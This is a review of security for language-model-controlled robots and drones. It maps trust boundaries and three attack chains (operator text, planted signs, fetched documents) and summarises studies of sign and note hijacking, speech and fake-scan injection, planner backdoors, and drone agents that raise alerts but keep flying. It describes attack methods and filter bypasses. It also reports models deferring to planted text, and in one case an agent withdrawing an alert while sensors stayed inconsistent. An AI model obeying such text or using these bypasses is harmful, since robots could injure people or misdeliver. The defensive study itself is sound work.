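# Isolating perception, retrieval and control in robots and drones that use language models

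## How a language model is connected to a robot's sensors and motors

In a robot that uses a language model, the model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. The model is trained on text and, nowadays, usually on images too. The robot can be a wheeled cart, a drone, a car or a humanoid. This approach is attractive because people can give the robot a task in ordinary words, and the model brings general knowledge that nobody had to program in. Google researchers released an early example, SayCan, in April 2022. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, SayCan's language model could break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, like first getting a rag and then going to the spill.

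In November 2026 tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The same month, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had moved metal brackets from bins to trays on two working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

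This openness to ordinary language creates a security problem. Such a robot acts on whatever its cameras capture and its software retrieves, so a misleading sign, a doctored document or a falsified sensor value can cause a physical movement. One answer is isolation, which restricts what one module can send to another so that a compromised module cannot freely direct the rest. Where those restrictions could be placed depends on how information travels through the robot.

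### One delivery, step by step

As a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot carries parcels around an office building. It has a camera, a laser scanner and wheel sensors. Most of its software runs on a server in the building, called an "edge" server because it is close to the robot. The language model runs elsewhere, on a provider's computers.

An operator types a request to bring the parcel at the front desk to room 214. Meanwhile the robot's sensors produce camera frames, laser distances and wheel counts. The perception module is the software that turns this data into a description of the scene, such as "corridor, clear for six metres, one person on the left, closed door ahead with a sign on it", followed by the words on the sign.

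Other software then looks up information that might help, such as the floor map, the building's rules about lifts and a log of yesterday's failed delivery. This information comes from the retrieval store, the documents, maps, logs or past experiences that the system adds to the model's input. A prompt builder combines everything, including the developer's standing rules and a list of the robot's skills, into one long input. It sends this to the planner, the language model that turns a task and a scene description into a sequence of actions. The planner returns a plan that begins with driving to the front desk, loading the parcel and taking the lift to the second floor.

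*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B et al., 2026) describes a translation module that converts the plan into calls the robot's software can execute. The controller, which is conventional software with no language model in it, turns approved actions into motor commands. After the robot moves, its sensors record the result, and the planner receives a new scene description so that it can check whether the step worked and correct the plan if it didn't. This feedback makes such robots adaptable, but it also means that a false observation can do damage on any cycle.

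The planner and controller are separate partly because of speed. Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra, the first of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is too long when a robot is about to tip over. Even in the humanoid test, where the language models wrote their own control code, a separate controller kept the robot balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). So most systems have an interface between the slow model and the fast software where a check can be added.

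### Why the planner cannot reliably tell an order from a description

By the time the prompt reaches the planner it is a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which a model's input is cut. The model computes a probability for the next token given all the tokens before it,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

and it writes the plan by choosing one token after another from these probabilities. The operator's request is somewhere in $x_1, \dots, x_n$. So are the words on the door sign. Any of them can shift the probabilities, and nothing in the formula gives one stretch of the sequence a right of command over another.

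Developers use headings or special markers to show where the operator's text ends and the scene description begins, and they train models to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate, and training produces a tendency that cleverly designed or merely unusual input can overcome. A program can send a database the query and the user's data separately, and the database will not execute anything that arrives as data, but a language model has no such separate channel.

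A language model that controls a robot should not be trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a sign or document, because some of them are legitimate. A delivery robot should change its plan when it reads a notice that the lift is out of order, or when it sees a detour arrow. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats the problem as one of authority, in which the robot has to establish both what a piece of text means and what that text is allowed to change. A filter that looks for malicious wording will miss text that is harmlessly worded but has no authority to override the operator.

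Prompt injection is a failure in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker writes into the channel meant for tasks, such as the operator's text box. In indirect injection, the text arrives through something the model reads while doing a task, such as a sign, a document or the output of a search tool.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two attacks that are easy to confuse because both come through the camera. In the first, someone puts up a sign, which the camera reads correctly, and the system gives the words an authority they shouldn't have. In the second, someone disturbs the image itself with a printed pattern or a light, so that the perception module gets the scene wrong. A more robust vision model helps against the disturbed image but not the sign, and better text recognition might even make the sign work from further away.

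### Two trust boundaries and six crossings

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) listed what could go wrong wherever data enters an architecture very like the delivery robot's. Their example is a ground robot with an edge server and a planner in the cloud. They drew every data flow between the parts and checked the important ones against STRIDE, a standard software security checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

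This is a design analysis. It included no attacks on robots, and it leaves validation on a physical platform to future work. It can therefore show which routes an architecture leaves open, but not how often attacks through them would succeed.

A trust boundary is a point where information passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Nagaraja and colleagues draw two, one around the edge server and one around the robot. The first encloses the operator's interface, the perception module, the prompt builder, the software that communicates with the language model, and an "orchestrator" that matches the steps of a plan to the robot's skills and sends commands. It also encloses three data stores, one for session memory, one for skills, and one for prompts and policies. The second encloses the robot's sensors, onboard computer and controller.

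Everything else is outside: the operator, the physical surroundings, a fixed camera in the building, external information services and the planner. The planner makes the decisions, but it belongs to a third party and runs on third-party machines, so the analysis treats its plans as untrusted advice that may be unsafe even when nobody has tampered with the planner.

Information passes between inside and outside at six crossings.

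| Crossing | What passes | Examples of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Operator and edge server | Task text in, status reports out | Injected instructions; altered reports that hide unsafe behaviour |
| (ii) Edge server and cloud planner | Prompt out, plan back | A well-formed plan that is physically unsafe |
| (iii) Fixed camera and edge server | Video in | A substituted feed; text placed in view |
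| (iv) External services and edge server, or external services and planner | Maps, weather, documents | False data; instructions inside a document |
| (v) Edge server and robot | Commands out, sensor reports and status back | Altered commands; old commands replayed when they are no longer safe |
| (vi) Robot and surroundings | Motion out, sensing in | False GPS signals; phantom obstacles; deceptive signs |

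Crossing (iv) covers two routes. The edge server can call a weather or map service itself, in which case it handles the answer. Or the planner can call a service while planning, in which case the exchange is entirely between the model's provider and the service. The second exchange itself does not cross the edge server's boundary, but Nagaraja and colleagues include it because its result comes back inside the plan.

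Different specialists have traditionally handled three groups of threats: stolen passwords and radio interception, images that fool vision models, and prompt injection. According to the analysis, these threats meet at the same interfaces. At crossing (v), for instance, an attacker could alter commands in transit or disturb the sensor reports. The words on a planted sign could also travel inwards over the same link without anyone tampering with the network. Encrypting the radio link would address the altered commands, but the link would still carry the sign's words to the planner.

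The analysis also shows that no component keeps a log that would reveal tampering, so after an accident investigators couldn't tell whether the cause was the operator's text, the plan, a sensor or the network.

The seriousness of each crossing depends on the machine. A drone flies far from its operator, which exposes the radio link and makes false GPS signals a bigger worry, but an attacker will rarely have it long enough to tamper with the hardware. Putting the language model on the robot removes the network threats to prompts and plans, but everything must then run on one small computer. Google DeepMind already offers such a model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs without a network connection (Innovation Post, *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*).

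### Three routes from outside to the motors

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attack chains across the crossings, and each reveals a check that the architecture lacks.

The shortest chain begins with the operator's text. A malicious operator, or someone using a stolen account, submits a request containing an injected instruction at crossing (i). The interface checks the request's form but cannot judge its intent. The prompt builder adds the scene, the rules and the session history, and sends everything to the planner at crossing (ii). If the planner follows the injected instruction over the rules, it returns an unsafe plan. The orchestrator then looks up the matching skills, and commands go to the robot at crossing (v) and become motion at crossing (vi). In two earlier sets of experiments, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, robots acted on such requests.

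Nothing between the operator's keyboard and the wheels independently judges the plan's content. The orchestrator checks only that the plan is well formed, so the plan's safety depends entirely on the planner's own training, which the injected instruction is meant to defeat. The paper describes two missing checks. A safety gate would check, independently of the planner, that an action is physically safe in the current state, including that speeds and destinations stay within safe limits. An authorisation gate would check deterministically that the action lies within the mission the operator approved. A robot that drives slowly and carefully to the wrong building would pass a safety gate but fail an authorisation gate.

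In the second chain, an attacker places text or a specially made pattern in view of the building's fixed camera. The video enters at crossing (iii), and the perception module turns it into a scene description, so the attacker's content becomes part of a text that the planner reads at (ii). The chain then continues through (v) and (vi) as before. No check on the conversion from picture to prompt ensures that words found in a scene reach the planner only as description. Nagaraja and colleagues contrast this with older vision systems, where a manipulated image could cause only a misclassification. The contrast makes the older systems sound safer than they were, since a car that misclassifies a stop sign is dangerous. But the range of possible harm does grow, because an injected instruction can replace the whole plan, while a misread object distorts one input to it.

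The third chain uses a document that the model provider's tools fetch. While working on a plan, the planner calls an external service that an attacker has compromised, and the service returns a page with hostile content. The plan comes back at (ii) looking like any other. The edge server has no record of the lookup and cannot inspect the page, so the missing check is on the fetched material. One robot task planner, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, can call Google Search, according to Innovation Post. A designer could switch such tools off or route every lookup through the edge server, but either choice would lose some convenience.

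Any of these attacks can also continue past the first cycle. If hostile text is saved in session memory, the prompt builder will fetch it again the next day without the attacker doing anything more.

These findings are slightly circular because the authors drew an architecture without a plan check and then found that it had none. They did not survey commercial robots, so it is unclear how many real machines share the gap. Researchers have paid attention to this part of the system. Of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 46 cover the interface where model output becomes an executable action.

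They cluster there because all three chains end with a plan arriving at (ii), commands leaving at (v) and motion at (vi), so a gate in front of the commands is in the path of every chain. But the gate has to judge each action using information about the world that an attacker may have supplied.

### False instructions, false facts and a compromised model

An attacker can corrupt the instructions the planner follows, the facts it uses to plan, or the model itself. How much isolation helps depends on which of these is corrupted.

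Isolating perception from planning protects best against false instructions. Suppose the perception module can send the planner only an object's type, position and speed, each in a fixed format. An attacker can then write anything on a sign, but the text cannot reach the planner. The robot also cannot learn from a sign that a lift is out of order, unless someone has provided a field for that. In practice, designers will want to let some free text through, which weakens the protection roughly in proportion to how much they allow.

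An attacker can also mislead a robot with false facts, without giving it an order. Liu and colleagues distinguish the integrity of instructions from the integrity of facts, and point out that a planner can be faithful to the operator and still produce the wrong plan if someone has forged an object's position or a report that the last step succeeded. For example, if an attacker swaps the labels of two rooms on the delivery robot's map, the robot will follow the operator's order but take the parcel to the wrong room. A filter for suspicious language won't detect the swap. Fixed formats don't help either, because a distance field accepts "4.0 metres" whether or not that is the true distance.

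Isolation offers more modest protection for facts. It can limit which source may set which value, so that a web page cannot change the robot's recorded position. It can also keep two sensors on separate paths, so that an attacker who controls one cannot overwrite the evidence from the other. Somebody still has to compare the two sensors' readings. A provenance label, which records where a value entered the system, helps to decide which reading to doubt but cannot settle which is true. Direct attacks on this kind of information have received little study. Only 4 of the 58 attack records in the same survey concern the robot's stored picture of its surroundings and its own position. According to the survey, such counts measure researchers' attention rather than danger.

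Instructions and facts are not always easy to separate. Nagaraja and colleagues illustrate their document chain with a knowledge-base entry that misstates the site's safety policy. They class it as indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable because the entry changes which actions the robot treats as permitted. But the entry is worded as a statement of fact, so a defence that strips out imperatives would miss it. Preventing documents from setting safety rules at all is more reliable.

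The remaining target is the model. Someone who can tamper with training data, or with a model file before the developer downloads it, can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. In BALD, a study of planners by Liu and colleagues, particular words, scenes or pieces of knowledge served as triggers, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Good results on ordinary tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The perception module can have a backdoor too, as the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes, and it then produces false facts from genuine images. Nagaraja and colleagues put tampering with the model out of scope, so none of their chains begins with it.

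Isolation can limit what a backdoored model can order, but it cannot detect or repair the model. If the planner can only choose from a list of approved actions, and a separate program outside the model allows or blocks each one, a backdoor can only cause harm through approved actions. Harm is still possible, since a parcel robot can block a fire exit using only "drive" and "stop". The separate program also has to be independent of the planner. A second language model used as the judge may have the same weaknesses as the planner if both are copies of one model or rely on the same scene description.

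### Planners that issue commands and networks that output motion

All of this assumes a planner that hands over a list of named steps, but many robots instead use a vision-language-action model. This is a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motion directly, as joint angles or gripper movements, often in short bursts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest robot model as one of these. Vision-language-action models account for 25 of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, compared with 14 for language models.

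Isolation is much harder when a single network turns camera images into movements than when a language model issues discrete commands. An authorisation gate can compare a command such as "Drive to the loading bay" with the approved mission and reject it, but a joint angle of 0.4 radians might belong to any mission. In a single network, the scene description and the plan may never appear in a form that other software can read, which leaves nothing to inspect between camera and motor. Liu and colleagues conclude that for such networks the action output may be the only place to enforce a limit. A safety gate still works there because it can detect excessive speed or an imminent collision from the output values. An authorisation gate has much less information for judging whether a movement belongs to the mission, and a backdoor that alters each movement very slightly could stay within every limit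 while the arm drifts off its path.

Many systems combine the two designs. According to Innovation Post, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and a vision-language-action model handles the movement. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes the same arrangement in the newer version. In a robot like this, a gate can inspect what the planner sends to the movement network. It is harder to check how the movement network, which also receives the camera images, interprets those instructions. A planted sign that never influenced the planner might still influence the movement.

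General-purpose models have also started to direct individual robot movements. According to Understanding Robots, GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a specialised robot model. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control at several levels of abstraction, down to direct motor commands. Which kind of system a robot is therefore depends on the interface its engineers choose rather than the type of model, and they have reasons to choose an interface that restricts the model less. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong reports, the robotics group Robocurve let Astra adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a new model response each time. Success at standing three bottles upright rose from 5 attempts in 10 to 10 in 10,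 and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A gate can still inspect every command in such a batch, but the later commands are based on an outdated observation.

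## Attacks through signs, speech and scene data, and how far input filters stop them

Since 2025 several research groups have measured how often planted text, speech or false sensor data changes the orders that a language-model planner gives a robot. Most of them report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted, but they count different things as success. In one study an attack succeeds if the planner chooses the wrong landing site, and in another it succeeds if a single word appears in the planner's output. Few of the tests involved a robot that moved.

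### Signs in front of drones and vehicles

The widest set of sign experiments is in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker who can place a sign where the camera will see it but cannot touch the robot or break into its network. The attacker also knows the robot's task and the standing instructions in its prompt, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. This is a fairly well-informed attacker, although the researchers point out that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation.

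They used a search program to find signs that worked across a set of images, then tested those signs on images the search had not used. In the first task, a drone in an emergency chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded one. In the second, a driving agent called DriveLM waits while pedestrians cross, and the sign is meant to change its manoeuvre. In the third, a drone tracker called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car, and the attacker has labelled a different car. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller open model. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

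| Task (new images) | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 51% of the driving scenes with a sign and in a third of them without one, so the sign accounts for about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o hardly ever made these mistakes without a sign but was easier to hijack with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. On the images used to design the signs, the highest rate in the results tables is 92.5%. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 95.5% for tracking, which does not match those tables.

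A casual attacker would do much worse than a skilled one on some tasks and almost as well on others. On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search also adjusted the sign's appearance. On the tracking task, success was only about five points lower with the plain version.

A planner that judges one image at a time might correct a misreading on the next frame. To test this, the researchers ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's height, viewing angle and light kept changing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when there was one.

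They also printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle stopped directly in front of it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle, 92.5% when it stood to the side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively. The evaluation used photographs taken in various positions and lighting conditions, so these are best read as rates of wrong commands, not collisions.

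In one of these trials, GPT-4o's written explanation correctly listed the vehicle ahead and mentioned that driving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended driving forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

CHAI's attacker knows what the robot has been asked to do. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the user's request and cannot test anything on the deployed system. In navigation tests with a camera on a real ground vehicle, success ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. However, the definition of success is loose because it only requires a target word to appear somewhere in the output. A model that quoted the sign while refusing to follow it would count as hijacked.

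Their simulations better show how much the attack depends on distance. In a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text in 92% of trials when the object carrying it filled 13% of the image, in 84% when it filled 5%, and in 8% when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 72% of trials at 13% of the image and in none at 5%. A sign across the street was therefore a weak attack on these models, but they date from 2024, and newer models may well read smaller print.

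### Notes in front of a robot arm

A robot arm works at close range, where a note can lie among the objects it handles. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with three coloured baskets, some plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note below the baskets. They asked three models to plan where a piece of fruit should go. They wrote 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, used three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command, and ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials, all on still images. An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket that the note called for.

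The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless greeting never changed the result. Success depended heavily on the type of note. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels failed in every trial. An attacker would use notes that claim the authority of an operator, a control system or a safety rule, and these succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command.

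More detailed orders made the attacks more successful. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule never worked when the operator only named a destination, but they worked in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the operator spelled the rule out. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. Explaining the task more fully may therefore fail to protect a robot.

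A keyword search found that the models mentioned the note when explaining their plans in 99.9% of 1,105 successful attacks. Such explanations need not reveal what caused a choice, but they fit the robotic car's behaviour in CHAI and suggest that the models read the text correctly and deferred to it.

The paper's explanation of why Qwen resisted the attacks so well is less convincing. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute it to inattention and write that Qwen always complied when it mentioned a note. But by their own counts, Qwen complied in 90 trials and explicitly rejected the note in about 345, almost four times as many. Those rejections make up a fifth of the roughly 1,700 attacks that failed against it. Inattention may still explain many of the other failed attacks, in which case a more conspicuous note could succeed more often.

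### Speech and fabricated obstacles

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested attacks through several channels on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2, a widely used set of software for passing messages between a robot's programs. An attack succeeded if the robot drove to a different zone from the one it had been ordered to go to. Dorzhiev tried three variants of injected text on five models, with 100 runs per variant. The first was an open instruction to abandon the task, and the other two relied on formatting.

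| Model | Parameters | Open countermand | First formatting variant | Second formatting variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter one failed every time, while two models in between always resisted the open countermand but never the other variants. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught these two to distrust certain phrases, which would explain why changing the format was enough to defeat them. The experiment tested only one model per size, from different families, so it cannot isolate the effect of size, but it does show that choosing a larger model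 is not a defence in itself.

The 100 runs are also less informative than they seem. Dorzhiev set every model to pick its most probable next token, so most runs repeated the same answer to the same text. They measure how consistently a model reacts to three texts, and a fourth might produce different results. Even the one intermediate result is partly an artefact, because in 15% of the DeepSeek runs for the last variant the provider's server took too long to answer, and Dorzhiev counted those runs as failed attacks.

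For speech, Dorzhiev generated spoken versions of the three texts, transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and passed the transcripts to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each variant was run 30 times. Two succeeded every time, and the third succeeded 29 times and timed out once. Whisper's transcript of the third had a word error rate of 92%, yet the model still picked out the intended destination, so poor transcription is not much of a safeguard. The recordings were synthetic and each went through the recogniser only once, so the test did not cover background noise, distance or the operator's own voice.

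The last channel is the robot's laser scan, which carries no instructions. The robot's software divides the scan into eight directions, turns the distances into a short description of what is near, and puts the description into the planner's standing prompt. Dorzhiev replaced the scan with fabricated readings that showed obstacles. In all 90 runs, across three patterns of false obstacles, DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as the attacker intended.

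The 100% result, from one model and three patterns, shows only that nothing in the system compared the scanner readings with other evidence, since a robot is supposed to turn or stop when its scanner reports an obstacle. To publish a false scan, an attacker must also already have access to the robot's internal message network, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same access would allow direct motor commands. Switching on ROS 2's authentication would keep such an intruder out.

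The false scan is still a concern because it is harder to notice than a stolen motor command. The planner issues every command, and each one is reasonable given the scene description. A monitor that checks commands against the reported surroundings would therefore approve them all, and the logs would show a robot avoiding obstacles. In one of the three patterns, the robot stopped even though the scan reported a clear way ahead, because the other directions looked blocked.

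### Drone agents that raise an alarm and carry on

Some of these attacks would matter less if planners could detect them and respond safely. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested whether they can, using drone missions written as conversations. Each turn, a language model receives telemetry and messages and replies with tool calls. The benchmark adds attacks on seven layers: sensors, perception, planning, control, the network, edge and cloud services, and the language model itself. It contains more than 20,000 attack scenarios, and each model was tested on the same 100. A model received credit for detection if it raised an alert within three turns of the attack's start, and for resilience if it responded safely within five turns, such as by hovering, landing, slowing down or returning home.

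Most models raised an alert, but many then kept flying. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 both detected every attack but responded safely in 33% and 17.5% of episodes, respectively. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most cautious. Nova 2 Lite detected 97% of attacks and responded safely in 88% of episodes, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 99% and 87%. In one published log, Kimi K2 Thinking raised alerts over several turns, changed its explanation of the cause, never switched to a safe mode, and withdrew the alert while the sensors were still inconsistent.

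The detection rates probably overstate the agents' ability to detect attacks. While an attack was active, the agents received a hint that named the affected layer and the general kind of threat, and the required answer format had a field for security alerts. Every test episode contained an attack, so the tests did not measure how often these models would raise false alarms on ordinary flights.

Ferrag and colleagues break down scores by type of software weakness, averaged over the models, but not by layer. Several of these types correspond roughly to particular layers.

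| Weakness | Examples in the benchmark | Attack detected | Weakness correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data of unverified origin | False GPS signals, phantom obstacles, forged mission details | 82% | 32% |
| Faulty authorisation | Weakened no-fly limits, suppressed return-to-home | 79% | 40% |
| Missing authentication | Hijacked flight commands | 81% | 69% |
| Flooding and jamming | Partial GPS jamming, overloaded radio links | 75% | 1% |
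| Tampered models and updates | Poisoned updates, backdoors | 74% | 4% |

Detection hardly varies from row to row, as one would expect if it depended largely on the hint, but success at naming the weakness varies enormously. The right response depends on which weakness is being exploited. A drone with a jammed GPS receiver can't rely on the usual return home, whereas one receiving forged commands should perhaps stop accepting commands by radio.

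Some individual figures look unreliable. The benchmark's published procedure checks for a safe response only after the agent has raised an alert, yet Gemini 3 Flash has a detection rate of 28% and a safe-response rate of 68%. The overall gap between detection and safe response is too wide and too common for such errors to explain, but the data aren't reliable enough to rank the models. The missions are also text without flight physics, so they don't show whether a given response would have saved the drone.

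### Warnings in the prompt and a check on the plan

The easiest defence to add is a sentence or two in the planner's prompt telling it to distrust text in the scene. In Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting test, such a warning cut attack success from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, from 5.0% to zero on Qwen, and from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Even with the warning, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule, so the 6.7% average understates the risk if an attacker writes one of those two.

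The same researchers also had the model check its own plan in a separate call, which reduced the attack success rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. They also tested masking, which uses a text detector to find and cover all writing in the image before it reaches the planner. No attack succeeded in 1,800 masked trials per model. None of the three defences reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task never required the robot to read. The researchers also didn't rewrite the notes to get around the defences, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know about them.

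*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combines a guarded prompt with a memory and a check on the planner's output. The planner is GPT-4o, and the robot, which has a camera and a laser scanner, searches a room for a red can. The attacks are direct injections through the operator's text channel. Some are overt, such as orders to cause a collision, while others sound reasonable but lead the robot away from its goal, which the paper calls goal hijacking.

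At each step the system assembles a prompt from fixed parts: the robot's role, its task, the permitted commands, the answer format and a security notice saying that the human instruction may come from an attacker. It adds the camera image, a map drawn from the laser scan, the operator's text and the previous commands with their results. GPT-4o must describe each input, state whether the instruction is an attack, and only then give a command. If the command is to move a distance $d$, ordinary code applies a rule to the laser distances $l(\theta)$ in the directions around the robot's heading:

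$$l(\theta) - |d| \ge d_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r].$$

The rule requires the robot to still have a clearance of $d_{\text{safe}}$ from every obstacle ahead after the move. If a move breaks this rule, the system queries GPT-4o again, up to three times, and abandons the mission if every retry fails. The system does not check turns and stops because the researchers regard them as inherently safe.

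Zhang and colleagues measure the result with a score of their own, the mission-oriented exploration rate or MOER. For $N$ trials, where trial $j$ took $s_j$ steps out of a maximum of $S_{\max}$,

$$\text{MOER} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{s_j}{S_{\max}}\, t_j, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} S_{\max}/s_j & \text{if the robot completed the mission} \\ 0.6 & \text{if time ran out} \\ 0.3 & \text{if the system broke off the trial.} \end{cases}$$

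A completed mission contributes 1 to MOER, however long it took. A trial that runs out of time contributes up to 0.6 and an interrupted one up to 0.3, with more credit for more steps. A robot that wandered until time ran out in every trial could therefore score nearly 0.6 without ever reaching the can, so MOER is neither a completion rate nor an attack success rate.

The defences raised MOER from 0.22 to 0.50 under overt attacks, about the level of an unprotected robot not under attack, and from 0.13 to 0.23 under goal hijacking. The gains were smaller on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory, from 0.36 to 0.50 under overt attacks and from 0.25 to 0.32 under goal hijacking.

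Zhang and colleagues recalculated their scores with other values in place of 0.6 and 0.3. Because MOER is linear in those two values, the recalculated scores give a rough estimate of the share of missions completed in the simulation. It is about 30% for the defended robot under overt attacks and close to zero in the other three conditions, including the defended robot under goal hijacking. Rounding leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty. If the estimate is right, the gain against goal hijacking came mostly from robots that kept going until time ran out, and "enhanced reliability" is a poor description of it.

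The paper's headline improvements of 30.8% and 325% are even harder to interpret. Each averages relative changes in metrics as different as token use and attack detection, and neither measures a drop in attack success. The 325% figure is so high largely because some starting values were near zero. With moving obstacles, for example, the detection rate rose from 2% to 44%.

With the guarded prompt, GPT-4o flagged only about 30% of the overt attacks and 32% of the goal hijacking, and the rest passed as genuine instructions. More than 90% of its flags were correct. The simulation comparisons switch the prompt, memory and distance rule on or off together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. But the distance rule is only a safety gate, which may explain why goal hijacking did more damage than orders to collide.

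### A filter that looks for hostile text

Dorzhiev also built a two-stage filter, which he calls a firewall, between the robot's text inputs and its planner. The first stage is ordinary code that checks each message against a list of suspicious words and patterns, and blocks any message that names both of the robot's zones. Messages that match nothing go straight to the planner. Messages that look suspicious but don't name both zones go to the second stage, where a separate language model classifies them as safe or malicious. If an error occurs at this stage, the filter blocks the message.

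The filter cut the average success rate of the known attacks from 83.5% to zero. Their patterns were already on its list, so any other result would have meant a programming error. Dorzhiev then disguised the instructions in 19 ways and ran each version 30 times. The robot obeyed the attacker in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2%.

All 58 successful attacks came from two of the 19 versions, one of which worked 30 times out of 30 and the other 28 times. The 10.2% is an average over the disguises Dorzhiev included, and a longer or shorter list would have changed it. For an attacker who has found one of those two versions, the success rate is close to 100%. Three more versions got past the filter and did no harm only because the planner didn't act on them, so the filter missed 5 of the 19 in total.

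The first stage classed all the successful attacks as clean, so the second stage never examined them. The second stage's language model might have caught some of them, but it receives only messages that the first stage flags as suspicious. Sending it every message would add a delay to each one.

Much of the filter's success came from the two-zone rule, which blocked whole families of disguised instructions without judging their tone. The rule suits a robot that only receives orders to go to one place, but it would also block the orders a delivery robot needs to carry something from one place to another. Dorzhiev reports no false alarms in 20 harmless commands, all of which named a single zone. Even for single-zone commands, 20 commands without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

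An earlier evaluation, which used a simplified version of the first stage, had produced a bypass rate of 52.6%. Dorzhiev corrected it after noticing that the tested code differed from the real filter. A filter's measured strength applies only to the exact version of the rules that was tested.

### Why recognising hostile text gives no guarantee

Suppose a filter $F$ passes or blocks each text $x$, and a planner $M$ turns whatever passes into an action. For the filter to guarantee safety, it would have to be true that

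$$\text{for every text } x, \text{ if } M(x) \text{ lies outside the mission, then } F(x) = \text{block}.$$

It is hard to show that something holds "for every text" because nobody has a list of the texts that make a given planner leave its mission. Which texts do so depends on the planner's training and changes whenever the provider updates the model. The RIPA results show that two models can react to the same text in opposite ways. A test can sample some texts and find no failures, but an attacker needs only one harmful text that the sample left out, and can keep looking for it.

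A word-list filter can also miss instructions that the planner can act on. The filter matches only characters, whereas a language model can recover an intention from a paraphrase, another language or a transcript with nine words in ten wrong. CHAI's signs worked in Chinese and Spanish as well as English. Using a language model as the filter narrows this gap, but then the filter's answer also comes from a model exposed to hostile text.

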